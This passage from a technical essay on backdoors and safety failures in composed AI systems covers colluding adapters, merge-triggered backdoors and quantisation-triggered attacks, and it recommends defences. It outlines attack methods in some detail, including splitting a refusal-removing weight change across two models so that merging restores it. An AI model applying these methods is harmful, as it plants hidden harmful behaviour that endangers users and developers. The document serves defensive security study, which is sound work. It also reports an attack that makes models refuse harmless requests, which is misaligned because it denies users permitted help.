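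A site with 10,000 adapters would have to test about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three to rule this out. *Colluding LoRA* concludes that exhaustive testing is infeasible. That is right for the site, but a developer needs to test only the combinations in use.

Merging whole models carries a similar risk. In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models whose backdoors worked no better than chance before merging and nearly always afterwards. The models included vision transformers like the assistant's encoder. Detectors found nothing unusual in the separate models.

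Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, explain one way to do this with language models. The attacker first computes a change $\Delta W$ whose removal from the weights disables refusals, then divides it into two parts with $\Delta U_1 + \Delta U_2 = 2\,\Delta W$. Averaging the altered matrices puts it back together:

$$\frac{(U_1 - \Delta U_1) + (U_2 - \Delta U_2)}{2} = \frac{U_1 + U_2}{2} - \Delta W$$

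The merged models gave harmful answers to 72–85% of requests, compared with 2–24% for merges of unaltered models. Before any merging, the rate of harmful answers had already risen from 3.1% to 26.3% in one altered Llama 2 model and from 1.0% to 23.3% in one altered Llama 3 model. A tester who compared these two models with the originals should have noticed the increase. The figures therefore don't fully support Li and colleagues' description of the separate altered models as about as safe as the originals.

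Quantising a model that behaves well can make it harmful, because many different weights round to the same value. If the compressed format allows only steps of 0.1, then 0.27 and 0.33 both become 0.3. An attacker can train a harmful model, work out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value, and then train the harmful behaviour away within those limits. The published model behaves well until someone compresses it, which restores the harmful behaviour.

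In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) made this attack work on GGUF, a popular family of compressed formats. GGUF is a harder target because it chooses the rounding scale for a whole group of weights at once, so the attacker can only estimate how far each weight can change without altering its rounded value. Even so, most of the rounded values survive. In tests on three language models and nine formats, compression raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points, of inserted content by 85.0 and of refusals of harmless requests by 30.1. Often an honest volunteer compresses the model and uploads the result, in which case the original publisher's signature and the volunteer's would both be valid. According to *AGENTQ* (2026), which extends the attack to AI agents, other researchers have applied it to vision models.

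Components can also interfere with each other without an attack. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon merged four public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B that had passed basic checks. Scores fell by 10.5 points on a mathematics test and 18.3 on a coding test. A merging method that halved the adapters' strength restored performance to about the original model's level. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites evidence that ordinary quantisation can erase a language model's safety training even when the model still scores well on a standard measure of quality.

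### What a contract for vectors would have to say

Software engineers face the same problem when they combine components, but they can specify what passes between them. Henrio, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Verifying the correct composition of distributed components*, define rules for connecting components and show that a system following those rules has a correct structure and can run safely. An operating system can also stop a picture-decoding program from opening a network connection, whatever its code contains. Chips can have similar limits, such as a memory-protection circuit that keeps one block from writing to another's memory. These limits hold even when the component is malicious, as long as nobody has tampered with the operating system or circuit that enforces them.

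The interface requires only that the assistant's connector supply 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. It doesn't specify what the vectors may mean or what they may cause the language model to do.

The developer could require image vectors to stay within the range seen for ordinary photographs. This might stop some crude attacks, but not BadVision, whose triggered pictures have vectors like those of a real photograph. Requiring image vectors to keep some distance from word vectors would target the attack in *Under the Skin*. But it might also reject harmless pictures, since the connector is meant to turn pictures into something the language model can use much like words.

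The developer ultimately wants to enforce the rule that the vectors describe the picture correctly. A program could do this only if it knew what was in the picture, which is what the system needs the encoder to determine.

Another approach is to limit what the vectors can affect. Some models keep image vectors out of the word sequence, and the language model reads them through separate cross-attention layers instead. Preliminary tests in *Under the Skin* suggest that such models resist its attack better, but the paper warns that the design may reduce performance and that attackers could adapt. The strictest version would replace the vectors with a choice from a fixed list. If a warehouse system only needs to identify which of 200 products is in a picture, the encoder side can send a number from 1 to 200. A backdoor could still make it send the wrong number, but nothing else. A fixed list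 would not carry enough detail for an assistant that answers open questions about photographs.

### What developers can do

**Testing the assembled system** is best at catching harmful behaviour that needs no trigger. A few dozen harmful requests would almost certainly expose the colluding adapters, and the same test should reveal Li and colleagues' merged models. Insecure code or inserted advertising would show up only if the tester tested for them. Ordinary tests would miss BadBone, Poison-then-Hide and the image attack in *Under the Skin*, because the tester doesn't have the trigger.

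The test has to use the exact version that will be deployed, including the compressed weights and every adapter. Three optional adapters and two compressed formats give $2^3 \times 2 = 16$ versions, which is manageable. The developer can record the hashes of all the files with each test result to identify which results are out of date when a file changes.

Experiments provide good support for repeating tests after every change. *SPQR* (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training without reducing the quality of its output, and concludes that testing at release is not enough. Models also need retesting after each step of a repair. Jin and colleagues pruned a fine-tuned model, which cut the attack success rate from 87% to 20% but also reduced accuracy from 93% to 62%. More fine-tuning on clean data restored the accuracy but raised the attack success rate to 48%,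 so a developer who tested only after pruning would have overestimated the repair.

A developer could compare encoders from two unrelated suppliers, following the reasoning behind diverse double-compiling. Two encoders produce different vectors for the same picture, so the developer would have to compare the system's final answers. Suppose a second version of the assistant uses a SigLIP encoder and its own connector. BadVision's pattern is computed for one altered CLIP encoder, so it probably wouldn't produce the same false picture through SigLIP. If one version describes a bus and the other a woman in a museum, something is wrong. The comparison might also expose an image made to imitate a trigger word, because the attacker designs it for one encoder and connector.

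The two versions will sometimes disagree about ordinary pictures, so the comparison is usable only if the false-alarm rate is low enough. Unrelated suppliers may also have trained on the same web pictures and learned the same accidental trigger. If both versions share a backdoored language model, a trigger word in the question will activate the backdoor in both. These points are inferred from how the systems work, so a developer would need to measure the benefit before relying on it.

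Developers can **limit what image content can cause the system to do** without knowing about the backdoor. The assistant outputs text or a command, and ordinary software can check a command before carrying it out. If the assistant can read a calendar and send email, the developer can let a photograph lead to a suggested calendar entry but require the user's approval before any email goes out. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) uses a similar approach. Its explicit capability contracts specify the rights available where two agent protocols meet, so a checker can trace a violation to the right that allowed it.

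Requiring the user's approval protects the email account but doesn't make the description accurate. If the assistant misdescribes a photograph, the user may approve an action based on false information, so the approval screen should show the photograph itself. A blind user may depend on the description, so a second description produced with an unrelated encoder would be more useful than another approval step.
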